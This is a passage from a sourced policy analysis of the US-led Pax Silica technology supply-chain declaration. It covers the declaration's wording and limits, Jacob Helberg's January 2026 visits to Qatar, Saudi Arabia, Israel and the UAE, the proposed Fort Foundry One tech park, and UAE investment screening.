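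Governments could protect such a refinery with a shared tariff or a guaranteed minimum price, but the signatories intend only to take "complementary actions as appropriate", and each decides for itself what is appropriate. Helberg has also spoken of anti-dumping mechanisms and "dependency caps", limits that governments would lower over time, but the Declaration mentions neither.

The signatories "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing "our respective policies" to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". Because the policies are "respective", each country keeps its own export controls and investment rules and can judge for itself when access becomes undue. A government could decide, for example, that a Chinese company renting computers in one of its data centres is ordinary business. Seven weeks after the summit, Helberg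 said that the members still needed a "shared basic understanding" of what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure.

In the last specific clause, the signatories "seek to build and deploy trusted information networks", including fibre-optic cables and data centres. The clause is looser than the Clean Network programme, since a signatory could build one trusted network and leave Huawei equipment in another.

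### A sharper version

NE Global published a tougher text as the "complete" Declaration. It is probably an earlier draft, since it contains the garbled phrase "countries with countries or entities of concern". It also has a paragraph, absent from the signed text, recalling President Trump's call for a new era of economic diplomacy. Most of the other differences concern China.

| Subject | Version in NE Global | Signed text |
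|---|---|---|
| Reliance on suppliers | "coercive dependencies" | "excessive dependencies" |
| Surplus production | "state-backed overcapacity" | "overcapacity" |
| Technology controls | "coordinating the enforcement" | "cooperation on the enforcement" |
| Source of undue access | "countries or entities of concern" | none given |
| Source of unfair practices | "third countries" | none given |
| Networks | "only trusted information networks" | "trusted information networks" |

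All these changes make the text milder. Unlike "coercive", "excessive" doesn't imply that a supplier has behaved badly. Removing "only" makes it easier to keep Chinese equipment in some networks. It isn't known who asked for the changes, but several founders had reason to, because China is the largest trading partner of Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The milder wording also suited the UAE, which could sign in January without calling China a country of concern.

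American officials kept using the sharper language, and some commentators have attributed it to the initiative as a whole. The signed text shows what a signatory has endorsed, but Helberg's speeches go well beyond it.

### What the Declaration lacks

Helberg told Reuters that the Declaration was "meant to be an operational document for a new economic security consensus", according to IBTimes UK's *US-Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China*. That description is generous, since the Declaration includes no budget, no deadlines and no secretariat to follow up the work. It also has no procedure for complaining about a member that does nothing or for expelling one that works against the others, and the text does not identify an adversary. Plans for joint investment took shape only in 2026, in separate documents.

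The Declaration does not entitle anyone to chips. It specifies no quantities and does not promise faster licences. Signing was evidently not a condition for getting chips either, since G42 had received its first approval before the UAE signed.

It is also unclear what a signatory gets that other participants do not. Taiwan sat in on the discussions without signing. In April 2026, Byrappa and colleagues still found no official explanation of the difference between signatories and other participants, and guessed that the others had committed to less. The Atlantic Council mentions one benefit, a "concierge" service to help signatories buy American AI products. That could save a government some time, but a customer as large as the UAE has little need for help reaching Nvidia.

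The declaration imposes no duties, but it can still affect how governments behave. In January 2026 BISI's *US-Led Tech Supply Chain Alignment 'Pax Silica'* forecast that Washington would use the initiative as a reference point when it raised export controls and investment screening with its allies, without formally requiring them to comply. An American official can ask a signatory how a Chinese port contract fits with the declaration it endorsed, and the signatory can ask how a refused chip licence fits with access to the full stack. Washington has the advantage because it issues the licences.

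### The Minerals Security Partnership

The United States had tried something similar in 2022, when the Biden administration launched the Minerals Security Partnership. It brought together 14 countries and the EU to develop mineral supply chains that relied less on China. Resources for the Future's *Renewed Efforts at Multilateralism in the Critical Minerals Sector* (2026) places the partnership within a wider policy of "friend-shoring", or moving supply chains to friendly countries.

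In a press briefing the week after the summit, Helberg said that the older partnership had mostly involved buyers of minerals, while Pax Silica involved the countries and companies that make and operate the silicon supply chain (Kyiv Post, *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*). The memberships differ less than he implied, since five of Pax Silica's seven founders also belonged to the older partnership: the United States, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia. Only Singapore and Israel were new.

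The larger change is that Pax Silica covers every layer of the supply chain, while the Minerals Security Partnership dealt with only one. The Atlantic Council considers this an improvement, because under earlier policies a country could be a favoured partner in one layer and a second-class one in another. It cites the UAE, India and Singapore, which objected to the diffusion rule because they thought it would keep them behind the frontier. A single forum also allows countries to trade across layers. The UAE's main assets, money and energy, were of little use to a minerals partnership, but in a coalition that also covers data centres, the UAE can offer both and ask for chips in return.

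ORF America's *An Unstructured U.S. Critical Mineral Strategy Takes Shape* describes Pax Silica as one of several overlapping and uncoordinated American initiatives, with a mandate that keeps widening. Energy security joined the agenda in 2026, probably because of the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. A separate Forum on Resource Geostrategic Engagement also covers minerals. This breadth and overlap could leave officials in smaller signatory countries unsure which meetings to attend.

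### The dispute over the loose design

Helberg defended the loose design at the Hudson Institute, saying Pax Silica would stay "flexible and plurilateral, not multilateral" because "not every country has every capability". A multilateral body generally has one set of rules for all its members, while a plurilateral arrangement lets interested members go ahead with a project without the others. He gave the example of Singapore, which has some of the world's most sophisticated port logistics and could help its partners modernise theirs. The State Department would begin with pilot projects involving one or a few countries and extend the ones that worked.

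The declaration's vagueness has several advantages. Australia has ore and the UAE has capital, so giving both the same obligations would make little sense, and a detailed treaty might have taken years to negotiate. Vagueness can also suit the members, because a government that makes a serious proposal early can influence what the coalition becomes. The Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica* finds the initiative "clear on purpose yet vague on implementation" and sees that as an opportunity for Australia, provided it acts soon.

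On the day the UAE signed, the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) published *Pax Silica — Can It Stop China?* (2026) by Christopher Cytera, a semiconductor executive. He found the membership criteria unclear and the commitments vague, and noted that important chip powers were missing. Taiwan and the Netherlands were only participants, and Germany, where TSMC is building a factory with about €5 billion in state aid, was absent except through the EU. Cytera concluded that Washington had chosen partners more for their political alignment than for their technology.

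Helberg told the December briefing that the State Department judges candidates on how well they fit American geopolitical priorities and what they can contribute to the supply chain. This answers Cytera only loosely, since American officials decide how much weight to give each criterion. Descriptions of the group have also been flexible. In February 2026, at the Washington think tank CSIS, Helberg called it a coalition of "the world's most technologically advanced economies", which fits Japan much better than Qatar.

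He had also told the Hudson audience that the group accounted for roughly 76% of the world's semiconductor manufacturing capacity. That seems too high for the nine countries that had signed by then. He was probably counting Taiwan and the European participants, which had not signed.

The EU, Germany and Italy had all signed by August 2026, closing some of the gaps, but the commitments have not become any firmer. The Lithuanian copy matches the December 2025 text almost word for word, so a government that joined later took on no more than the founders had. Cytera wanted the coalition to define who qualifies, give partners clear responsibilities and set out specific joint projects. Helberg's pilots could supply the projects, but the coalition would need a different document to assign responsibilities.

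Cytera also pointed to a contradiction in American policy. The Trump administration was asking partners to coordinate their export controls and investment screening, but shortly before the summit it had decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25% fee. He quoted Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, who called this "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington."

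Helberg replied that winning the AI race takes "the best innovation and the most diffusion", Kyiv Post reported. He acknowledged that spreading American technology creates more competition, but thought the administration had struck the right balance. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's fuller account of the reasoning, the United States keeps the newest chips for its allies and sells earlier generations more widely, and the income helps Nvidia pay for the next generation, which keeps China about 18 months behind.

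This makes the policy more coherent than Chavez allows, since the H200 was already a generation old and G42 had just received permission to buy newer chips. But it doesn't resolve the complaint about fairness, because Nvidia can sell its older products in China and the Dutch government could fairly ask why ASML should not do the same. A country that gives up Chinese business for the coalition also has no assurance that Washington won't later let an American company take it.

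Tariffs raise a similar difficulty. Helberg's February 2026 appearance before the House Foreign Affairs Committee exposed a tension between courting allies and alienating them with tariffs and claims on Greenland and Canada, according to Legis1's *State Department's Helberg Pitches "Pax Silica" to House Foreign Affairs Panel*. Helberg had told the Hudson audience that tariffs were "probably our biggest source of leverage", and they may well have brought some governments into negotiations. But tariffs are a threat to use partners' dependence on the American market against them, and partners who signed up to escape pressure from Beijing will notice the resemblance.

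The Atlantic Council is friendlier to the design and proposes three additions. One is a fund to build refineries in the countries that mine the minerals, because Australia and India alone cannot meet the coalition's needs. Mining countries would then have a reason to sell to the coalition, and China would refine less of their ore. Helberg seems to have had another arrangement in mind, since at the Hudson Institute he talked of getting minerals "out of Africa and into places that have refineries". Using existing refineries would be quicker, but it would offer African governments little beyond what China offers now, and the Atlantic Council warns that exporting raw ore will not solve the coalition's mineral problem.

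It also recommends an agreement that would let skilled workers move easily among the signatories, along with joint training and mutual recognition of qualifications. The coalition is short of clean-room engineers, power-plant operators and scientists who specialise in chip materials. The UAE would gain from such an agreement, since it recruits most of its engineers abroad. The agreement looks unlikely, because in September 2025 the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on many new visas for skilled workers. Joint training would be easier to agree on, though training an engineer takes years.

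The third proposal concerns standards. A company may need to change an AI product that is legal in one country before selling it in another, and the Atlantic Council hopes Pax Silica could bring the rules closer together. The main obstacle is Europe. Helberg said in January that Washington and the EU "deeply diverge" on software and AI, although they agreed on much of economic security. The EU signed in June, but this did not oblige it to change its AI law. Common standards may be more realistic among countries with lighter rules, including the Gulf states.

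Even with all three additions, members would have to believe that the coalition will last. The Atlantic Council argues that they must see value in it "beyond the next three years", roughly the time left in Trump's term. They have reason to doubt that it will last, since the Trump administration abandoned the diffusion rule four months after its predecessor issued it, and a non-binding text is easier to drop than a regulation. Jeffrey Bean is more hopeful in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, written after the second summit. He lists the usual criticisms, that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership, but still considers it the best placed of such efforts. The growth in membership partly supports his view, though a text that is so easy to sign will attract signatures whether or not the projects succeed.

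Helberg's best answer to the charge that the Declaration was vague was that the United States makes its demands elsewhere. When his host at the Hudson Institute asked about partners that had been happy to do business with both Washington and Beijing, Helberg rejected a "purity test", saying that "you would quickly run out of friends". He described the approach as "trust but verify" and said partners had to adopt "very specific, pretty strict standards" and safeguards. The UAE had already accepted conditions of this kind in the AI Acceleration Partnership and in the licences for G42. Those conditions limit what an Emirati company can do with its chips far more than the Declaration does.

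## January 2026: Jacob Helberg's tour of the Gulf and Israel

The UAE was one of two countries that signed the Declaration during Helberg's mid-January 2026 trip to Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Israel. The trip also produced a separate technology agreement with Israel. Its stated purpose was broader than recruitment. The National's *What is Pax Silica* (2026) reported that Helberg would hold bilateral meetings until 18 January to further American economic ties and "advance partnerships in emerging technologies".

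Helberg announced that Qatar and the UAE would join in a Reuters interview that appeared in The Express Tribune's *Qatar and UAE to join US-led effort to bolster technology supply chain* (2026). He called Pax Silica a "coalition of capabilities", meaning that a country earns its place through its industries and companies. He also said that the two countries were moving from a "hydrocarbon-centric security architecture" to "silicon statecraft". The United States had protected Gulf states largely because the world needed their oil and gas, and Helberg wanted chips and data centres to become the reason instead. Oil and gas revenue still pays for the data centres, so the change is less complete than the slogan implies.

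### Qatar signs in Doha

Qatar became the eighth signatory on Monday 12 January. MeriTalk's report on the State Department's welcome gives that date, as does *Qatar and the United States Sign the “Pax Silica” Declaration* (2026), from Qatar's Ministry of Commerce and Industry, although the ministry's web page is dated 14 January. Some accounts give the 13th, probably because newspapers covered the ceremony the next day. The ministry's English text calls Helberg "Jacob Heilbrunn", so its exact wording may not be reliable.

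Ahmed bin Mohammed Al-Sayed, the minister of state for foreign trade affairs, signed for Qatar. Helberg said the US and Qatar would immediately start on joint investments, according to The Peninsula's *US says Qatar to play central role in AI-era economic order* (2026). They would invest in critical minerals in Africa and elsewhere through platforms such as TechMet, a minerals investment company, and would also modernise logistics routes and build data centres. TechMet was a cautious place to start because Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and the US government's International Development Finance Corporation already owned shares in it. Al-Sayed met the corporation's chief executive on the sidelines of the ceremony.

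Helberg also invited Qatar to a ministerial meeting on critical minerals in Washington, as Johnson reported in *Qatar, US ink Pax Silica Declaration to enhance economic security ties* (2026). That much less exclusive gathering brought together 54 nations in February, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Rep Young Kim Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing* (2026).

Like the UAE, Qatar offers the coalition capital and cheap energy. It also produces about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling. The State Department called Qatar "an indispensable partner" and used the same phrase for the UAE two days later.

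The Qatari government gave mainly domestic reasons for joining. The ministry linked the signing to Qatar's long-term development plans and its wish to become a regional hub for AI, and Al-Sayed pointed to the cloud facilities that American companies had built in the country. Neither mentioned Israel. Helberg described Pax Silica as a chance for the whole region to move "from political rivalry to economic interoperability", according to Arab News' *Qatar joins US-led Pax Silica Alliance* (2026).

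Arab News quotes Al-Sayed as saying that sovereignty is no longer just about borders but about securing AI supply chains, while The Peninsula attributes nearly identical words to Helberg. Helberg is more likely to have said them, because the passage begins by describing what "Qatar recognises" and matches the rest of his speech. If so, an American official gave the boldest account that day of how Qatar's outlook had changed.

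Qatar has stayed involved since then. Al-Sayed attended the June summit in Washington and signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity with the United States. *Minister of State for Foreign Trade Affairs Participates in Pax Silica Summit* (2026), from Qatar's Ministry of Commerce and Industry, describes the statement as an annex to the Declaration.

### The Saudi stop

Saudi Arabia did not sign on to Pax Silica during Helberg's visit, and the two governments said little about the visit in public. Jewish Insider's *Jacob Helberg is betting AI will be a bridge* lists the kingdom among his four stops, while The New Arab's *What is Pax Silica and why Qatar, UAE joined the US-led alliance* (2026) mentions only the other three. The visit roughly coincided with the Future Minerals Forum, a conference the Saudi government hosted in Riyadh from 13 to 15 January.

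Helberg was assembling a group of chosen partners, whereas Saudi Arabia was using the forum to present itself as a meeting place for everyone. Arab News' *Saudi minister casts minerals as global priority as FMF draws 100+ countries* (2026) reported that more than 100 countries took part and quoted the industry minister, Bandar Alkhorayef, on "a new era of global development, prosperity and stability through minerals". The Saudi Ministry of Industry and Mineral Resources' *5th Future Minerals Forum Concludes with 21,500 Attendees* (2026) counted 132 agreements and memoranda worth $26.6 billion. Such totals mix firm contracts with statements of interest, but they suggest that Riyadh could attract mining partners without joining an American coalition.

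Audrey Robertson, an assistant secretary at the US Department of Energy, used the forum to seek mining partnerships with Saudi Arabia (Arab News, *US seeks mining partnerships with Saudi Arabia, energy official says*, 2026). Two months earlier, the American rare earth company MP Materials had agreed to build a refinery there with the Saudi state miner Maaden and the US Defense Department. Humain, the Saudi AI company, had received the same chip approval as G42. Bilateral deals with Washington were therefore already giving Saudi Arabia much of what a Gulf state might hope to gain from Pax Silica.

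Saudi officials also had some reason to be tired of declarations. Trump had announced a large package of agreements on a visit in May 2025, and most of them were still unimplemented six months later. A source told Axios that the Saudis were disappointed that many had been "left on paper" (*U.S. and Saudi Arabia working to finalize defense pact*, 2025).

During the tour, The National wrote that it was unclear whether Washington would invite Saudi Arabia to join. On 29 January, Helberg told the Hudson Institute that India would join in February and that he was talking to partners in Europe, Asia and the Western Hemisphere, but he named no further Gulf candidate. His prepared remarks mentioned Saudi Arabia only as a size comparison for how much the American economy would grow that year.

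Saudi Arabia was also absent in November 2026, when ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, a later text on protecting sensitive AI technology. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists Israel, Qatar and the UAE among them. Saudi Arabia's absence is only weak evidence about its intentions, because most Pax Silica governments did not sign either.

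The Saudi position on Israel is clearer. The UAE and Bahrain established diplomatic relations with Israel in the Abraham Accords of 2020, and Morocco followed that December. Trump has pressed Saudi Arabia to join the accords. The Soufan Center (2025), a security research organisation, reported in November that Saudi leaders were resisting, and quoted a Saudi document that calls for an independent Palestinian state on the 1967 borders with Jerusalem as its capital. Axios reported that American and Saudi officials were discussing at the time how to resume talks on normalisation.

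The events of 2026 seem to have moved Saudi Arabia further from Israel and the UAE closer to it. In June, The Deep Dive (2026), citing the Financial Times, described a proposed regional security pact that would give Iran formal guarantees and probably leave Israel out. Diplomats doubted that the UAE would join, because it had moved much closer to Israel since the American and Israeli campaign against Iran began. But Cinzia Bianco of the European Council on Foreign Relations told DW that she found a severe split between Saudi Arabia and the UAE hard to imagine, and pointed out that both sat on the Board of Peace, which Trump created to oversee Gaza.

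Saudi Arabia has not broken with Washington (Chatham House, *Saudi Arabia still views the US as its main strategic partner*, 2026), but it prefers to lead groups of its own. After attacks on its tankers and Red Sea oil facilities in July, it gathered representatives of 43 countries and the EU in Riyadh to discuss a maritime coalition, offered to host the headquarters, and won the support of 14 states.

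### The joint statement in Jerusalem

Israel had signed the Declaration in December, so Helberg went there for a bilateral agreement. On 16 January the two governments launched a Strategic Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, Research, and Critical Technologies. The *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (Jewish Virtual Library, 2026) calls the partnership "a cornerstone" of Pax Silica.

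The statement covers joint research and investment in AI, semiconductors, robotics, space, materials and energy. On AI, it mentions health care, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, along with training programmes and shared research platforms. On semiconductors, it only expands existing research projects between companies from the two countries. The two countries also promise to work more closely on research security, which means keeping sensitive results and equipment away from hostile governments.

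The Joint Economic Development Group, an older forum for American and Israeli economic officials, will act as the steering committee. The partnership therefore has a named body to follow up the work, which the Declaration lacks. It is legally no stronger than the Declaration, because it creates no binding obligations and commits neither side to spend money.

The statement also says that Israel's research and technology sector will become a secure "Pax Silica node", but does not define the term. It may mean that Israeli laboratories and companies will follow common security rules and then take part in the coalition's projects. The statement does not mention the Gulf states or normalisation.

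Helberg's speech at the ceremony had a different tone from his remarks in Doha, where he had talked about economic ties replacing political rivalry. In Jerusalem he praised Trump and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu for refusing to retreat under pressure, and told his hosts that "Strength produces peace," according to *Signing of the U.S.-Israel Joint Statement (Pax Silica Framework)*. The two views are compatible, but Israeli aircraft had bombed Doha four months earlier, and an official there might have noticed that he chose this message for Israel.

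The City of David, an archaeological site in East Jerusalem, was also a strange choice of venue for someone hoping to win over Arab governments. Israel captured East Jerusalem in 1967, and most governments regard it as occupied. The Saudi document envisages Jerusalem as the capital of a Palestinian state.

### Fort Foundry One

The most ambitious part of the plan is in a separate memorandum of understanding, which Helberg signed with Erez Eskel, the head of Israel's National AI Directorate. Globes, which had seen the text, reported its contents on 26 January in *US tech park in Negev may have nuclear power plant*. Israel would set aside 16,000 dunams (about 4,000 acres) for a technology park called Fort Foundry One, in the Negev desert or near the border with Gaza. The site would cover a little over six square miles, compared with ten for the Abu Dhabi AI campus.

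Israel would lease the land to the United States for 99 years. It would keep sovereignty over the site, but the Americans would run it day to day and provide most of the investment. American and Israeli companies would make chips, operate advanced computers and develop AI there. Israel also promised to complete licensing and permits within 120 days, much faster than usual for a project of this size there.

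The US government influences the Abu Dhabi campus mainly through licences and security conditions. At Fort Foundry One it would hold the lease, which would give it much more direct control but also more of the cost and political risk, especially if the two governments chose the site near Gaza.

The power supply is the least settled part. Globes reported that officials had raised the possibility of a nuclear reactor, but the memorandum refers only to "high-intensity energy infrastructure". Israel has not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes it very difficult for other countries to supply it with reactors. One idea was to operate the reactor on Israeli territory under American regulation. Lawyers and regulators would have to work out an arrangement with few if any precedents, and that alone could take longer than building the data centres.

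The memorandum is a declaration of intent, and any new legislation would have to go through the normal parliamentary process. Neither government seems to have announced a site, an investor or a starting date by December 2026. A chip project separate from Fort Foundry One has moved further. In a Hebrew article for Globes in November, Aharon (2026) described a private park in Ashkelon, a coastal city north of Gaza, with a planned investment of about 5 billion shekels. Its backers include a company part-owned by Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military.

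Israel had its own reasons to sign quickly. It was negotiating with Washington for relief from Trump's tariffs, and Netanyahu had recently announced that he wanted to end American military aid within a decade. Globes connects the agreement to that goal, since joint investment would partly replace the relationship between donor and recipient.

### The India–Middle East–Europe corridor

Globes also reported that Fort Foundry One would connect to the India–Middle East–Europe Economic Corridor (IMEC). The United States, India, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, the European Union, France, Germany and Italy announced the corridor at the G20 summit in New Delhi in September 2023. Ships would carry goods from India to the Gulf, trains would take them across the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Jordan to the Israeli port of Haifa, and other ships would carry them on to Europe. The plan also includes data and electricity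 cables and a hydrogen pipeline.

The war in Gaza began a month later and stalled the political side of the project. Sections of the railway in Saudi Arabia and Jordan are still unbuilt, and the Saudi government would have to accept regular freight traffic with Israel, which it does not recognise. Neither Israel nor Jordan signed the 2023 memorandum, although the route crosses both.

The corridor is supposed to be the technology park's main route for data and energy. A fibre-optic cable costs far less than a railway and attracts less attention, so the data link could plausibly come first. It would give data centres in the UAE a faster and more secure connection to Europe than they have through the Red Sea, where ships and fighting have damaged cables. But the direct land route from the UAE to Israel crosses Saudi Arabia, so an important part of the plan depends on the Saudi government, the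 only one on Helberg's tour that did not sign anything.

The New Arab lists the corridor among the subjects that Pax Silica members have discussed. The corridor fits Helberg's interest in logistics, which he told the Hudson Institute had been "under explored" in the debate about industry. He declined to describe specific projects because they were "still coming together".

### Shared supply chains and normalisation

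Helberg thinks commerce can prepare the way for diplomacy, because companies that work across a border want to keep doing so and officials with a common project find things they agree on. He told Jewish Insider that the administration's goal was to expand the Abraham Accords, and that his trip had led Israel and Qatar to agree "that shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies".

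Helberg repeated the argument on 24 February as the only witness at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing. "Qatar and Israel now sit inside the same economic framework," he said, according to Jewish Insider, adding that traditional diplomacy could not have accomplished this. He spoke of "a new road toward normalization" and cited the UAE, which he said had joined the Abraham Accords "incredibly early at great political cost to itself".

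Helberg overstated the case when he described the tour as the first time Qatar and Israel had come under one framework. Both have belonged to the World Trade Organization since the 1990s. They signed the same Declaration at separate ceremonies a month apart, and it does not cover ideology or relations between its members. Qatar accepted that Israel's presence was no reason to stay out, which has some significance after the events of the previous autumn but falls far short of normalisation.

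Qatar and Israel have no diplomatic relations. On 9 September 2025 Israeli aircraft attacked Hamas figures in Doha and killed a Qatari security guard, and Qatar then scaled back its mediation between Israel and Hamas. Netanyahu later expressed regret to the Qatari prime minister at the Trump administration's urging. Israeli officials distrust Qatar because it hosts Hamas officials and supports the Muslim Brotherhood. Jewish Insider, which reported Helberg's hopes sympathetically, judged that normalisation "appears distant".

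An older precedent is also discouraging. Israel opened a trade office in Doha in 1996, when a peace settlement with the Palestinians looked possible. Business contacts lasted for more than a decade without leading Qatar to recognize Israel, and ended when Qatar closed the office in January 2009 in protest at an earlier war in Gaza.

The structure of Pax Silica makes it easy for Qatar and Israel to take part without dealing with each other. Most of the projects Helberg announced on the tour were between the United States and one other country. He told the Hudson Institute that "right now we're involved in everything", and that most of the supply chain's final customers were American companies. For example, Qatar can invest in an African mine with American partners while Israel designs chips for an American company. The Qatari ministry's list of Al-Sayed's meetings at the June summit includes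 meetings with the UAE, Kazakhstan, the Philippines and Singapore, but none with Israel.

The Atlantic Council's *American AI leadership can open a new chapter for Middle East integration* is more optimistic. It argues that countries will come to need computing as they need water and power plants, and that they are turning to American companies for it. This could help integration if governments in the region built shared facilities or cables, but it could equally leave each of them with its own link to an American supplier.

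At the Hudson Institute, Helberg attacked a similar theory, calling it naive to believe that "economic integration would inevitably lead to geopolitical stability". He was talking about China, and he could reply that Washington now chooses its partners carefully and has no need to trust a rival. But Qatar and Israel did not choose each other, and their relationship is more like the one between the United States and China than the one between, say, Japan and Australia.

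The UAE best supports his argument. It has recognised Israel since 2020, kept diplomatic relations through the war in Gaza, and has a free trade agreement with Israel that took effect in 2023. G42 had already signed a memorandum with two Israeli state-owned defence companies in July 2020, about six weeks before Trump announced the recognition accord. Helberg said he had seen "nascent collaboration" between the two countries' technology sectors on his trip, and was struck by how comfortably people in business kept politics separate.

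Even so, the Emirati leadership made a political decision to normalise relations with Israel in 2020, for reasons that included shared hostility to Iran and the prospect of American weapons, and most of the trade followed. Keeping business and politics separate also weakens the case for normalisation, because a Gulf government has less commercial reason to recognise Israel if its companies can already work with Israelis. The initiative's appeal and its limits both come from what The New Arab described as "bypassing unresolved political issues", including Gaza.

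Joining a group with Israel was therefore a much smaller step for the UAE than for Qatar. American, Israeli and Emirati officials met in June 2026, which would have been hard to imagine with a Qatari delegation. Abu Dhabi faced a more difficult question about how membership would affect its business with China.

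## 14 and 15 January 2026: what the UAE committed to and expected in return

Saeed Al Hajeri and Jacob Helberg signed the Declaration on Wednesday 14 January at the Zayed National Museum in Abu Dhabi. Al Hajeri called it a day of pride for the UAE, according to Aletihad (2026). The US embassy had already welcomed the UAE's participation in a post on X two days earlier. Hit 96.7's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica coalition* reported that Al Hajeri said the UAE had attended the December launch and was among the first countries Washington invited.

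The ceremony was attended by Thani Al Zeyoudi, the Emirati minister of foreign trade; Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba; and Eric Gaudiosi, the acting head of the US embassy. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Signs Pax Silica Declaration* mentions nobody from G42 or MGX, and its guest list, which may be incomplete, does not include Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs both. The people making promises that day were mostly diplomats and ministers, but companies would have to find the money and build the data centres.

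Helberg said the US and the UAE could approach everything from fusion energy to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) "as cofounders", according to EnterpriseAM. He wrote on X that the signing took the two countries "beyond the traditional dynamics of buyer and seller", The National reported, but in January 2026 the UAE was still a buyer that needed American licences.

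### Who promised what

Later accounts often merge four sets of statements from these two days. They differ in who was speaking and in how much anyone promised.

| Statement | Whose words | Main promise | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Declaration, 14 January | All the signatories | To cooperate on supply chains and "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to technology | Non-binding, with no sums or dates |
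| State Department media note, 14 January | The US government, describing both sides | To "explore opportunities" for joint projects | A promise to look for projects |
| Officials' remarks, 14 January | Al Hajeri, Al Otaiba and Helberg, each speaking separately | Closer partnership and, from Al Hajeri, faster investment review | Expectations and political assurances |
| Joint statement on the Economic Policy Dialogue of 15 January | Both governments | To continue existing deals and talk about new ones | Non-binding, and mostly a record of discussions |

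The UAE accepted the same loose undertakings as the seven founders when it signed the Declaration. The Declaration contains none of the "standards and guardrails" that, according to Aletihad, the coalition aims to set for the semiconductor sector.

The media note is more specific about areas of cooperation. UAE Preferred, a website that promotes business between the two countries, reprints it in full. The governments "will explore opportunities to partner on flagship projects" in connectivity, including 6G (the next generation of mobile networks), computing and data centres, advanced manufacturing, logistics, mineral refining and processing, and energy. They promise only to explore, so a government could keep the promise by holding a few meetings. UAE Preferred's own commentary adds semiconductor fabrication, which the note does not list and which would be a far larger undertaking for a country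 without an advanced chip factory.

The list in the note resembles the one in the Declaration but leaves out AI models and software applications. The remaining items are mostly physical and expensive, which suits a partner with capital and cheap power. The State Department also wrote that both countries would address "coercive dependencies", although the Declaration that Al Hajeri signed uses the milder phrase "excessive dependencies". Because the stronger phrase comes from an American account of Emirati intentions, it is weak evidence that Abu Dhabi had adopted Washington's view of China.

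Al Otaiba (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*, wrote that Pax Silica would help keep innovation open, "protected by strong safeguards and guided by shared standards". He mentioned AI, critical minerals and infrastructure, but no project or sum. Helberg called the UAE a "cherished partner of choice for the United States for decades to come", but he could not guarantee this, since a later administration can choose its own partners.

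In an interview with Uppal of Reuters on the day of the signing, Helberg explained more clearly what Washington wanted from Abu Dhabi. He divided the supply chain into logistics, industrial capacity, and capital and energy, which he called arteries, muscle and fuel. He said that the UAE could make "meaningful and important contributions in all three". The UAE is strongest in logistics, as an operator of large ports, and in capital and energy, as an energy exporter with large state funds.

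### The Economic Policy Dialogue

Al Hajeri and Helberg met again the next day to chair the eleventh US–UAE Economic Policy Dialogue, a regular meeting on trade, investment and related subjects. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the joint statement on 26 January. It is the most cautiously worded of the four, with mainly the verbs "discussed", "reiterated", "explored" and "welcomed".

Much of the statement was about trade. Al Hajeri put non-oil trade between the two countries at more than $38 billion in 2024 and $19.3 billion in the first half of 2025, up 3.4% on a year earlier. The statement also repeated the UAE's $1.4 trillion investment pledge, which would require investing nearly four times the 2024 trade figure every year.

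The two men also discussed "how to operationalize" the Declaration. Helberg had presented it as an operational document in December, so this discussion suggests that the work had not yet begun. The statement does not specify which projects they had in mind, who would pay for them or when the two sides would report back.

On minerals, the delegations "discussed coordinating investment in third-country projects". This makes sense because the UAE has little ore but has money for mines and refineries in Africa or Central Asia, and American officials want those projects to have owners who will sell to the coalition. Abu Dhabi's International Resources Holding had already bought 51% of Zambia's Mopani copper mines in 2024. In October 2025 the Abu Dhabi state fund ADQ joined the US International Development Finance Corporation and the investment firm Orion Resource Partners in a minerals consortium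 with about $1.8 billion in initial commitments.

The joint statement is thin compared with these deals, because it names no country, mineral or company. In Doha three days earlier, Helberg had at least named TechMet as a vehicle for joint investment. Coordination could still be useful if it kept Emirati and American investors from bidding against each other, or if it directed money towards refining, where China's hold is strongest and private investors are most reluctant. The statement does not mention refining in other countries.

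Al Hajeri and Helberg agreed to "explore potential areas of cooperation" on minerals, energy security and water within I2U2, a group of India, Israel, the UAE and the United States. They also backed the India–Middle East–Europe corridor and stressed the need for more port and rail capacity. Both schemes are older than Pax Silica and overlap with it, and it is unclear which of them would handle a joint minerals project.

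Two items further down the agenda were more concrete. One was a proposed Science and Technology Agreement. The United States usually makes such agreements binding, so this one might eventually create legal obligations, though probably only on matters such as research exchanges and intellectual property. The other was a framework between the US Treasury and the UAE on illicit finance, which the two sides expected to launch in 2026. It has some bearing on chips because smugglers and sanctions evaders rely on shell companies, and a bank may notice a suspicious buyer before an export official does.

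### How the United States reviews foreign investment

Al Hajeri's most specific claim, made to The National, was that the UAE, as a trusted partner, would be able to fast-track its investments in the United States through CFIUS, the American committee that screens foreign investments for security risks. Faster reviews would help Abu Dhabi a lot. In its annual report to Congress for 2025, CFIUS counted 18 full notices from Emirati investors, behind only China with 33 and Japan with 23. If the UAE comes close to meeting its $1.4 trillion pledge, its investors will file many more.

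The Treasury Department chairs the committee, and eight other departments and offices, including State, Defense and Commerce, are permanent members. Most filing is voluntary, but investors often file because clearance normally protects a deal from being reopened. Without clearance, the committee can examine a purchase years later, and the president can order the buyer to sell.

American law requires a filing in two main situations. The first is when the American company makes a critical technology that it would need permission to export to the investor. The second is when an investor in which a foreign government has a substantial interest acquires a substantial interest in a company that deals in critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive personal data. This second rule matters a great deal to Abu Dhabi's state funds. The committee can waive it for an investor that shows its government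 does not direct its investments, but it granted no such waiver in 2025.

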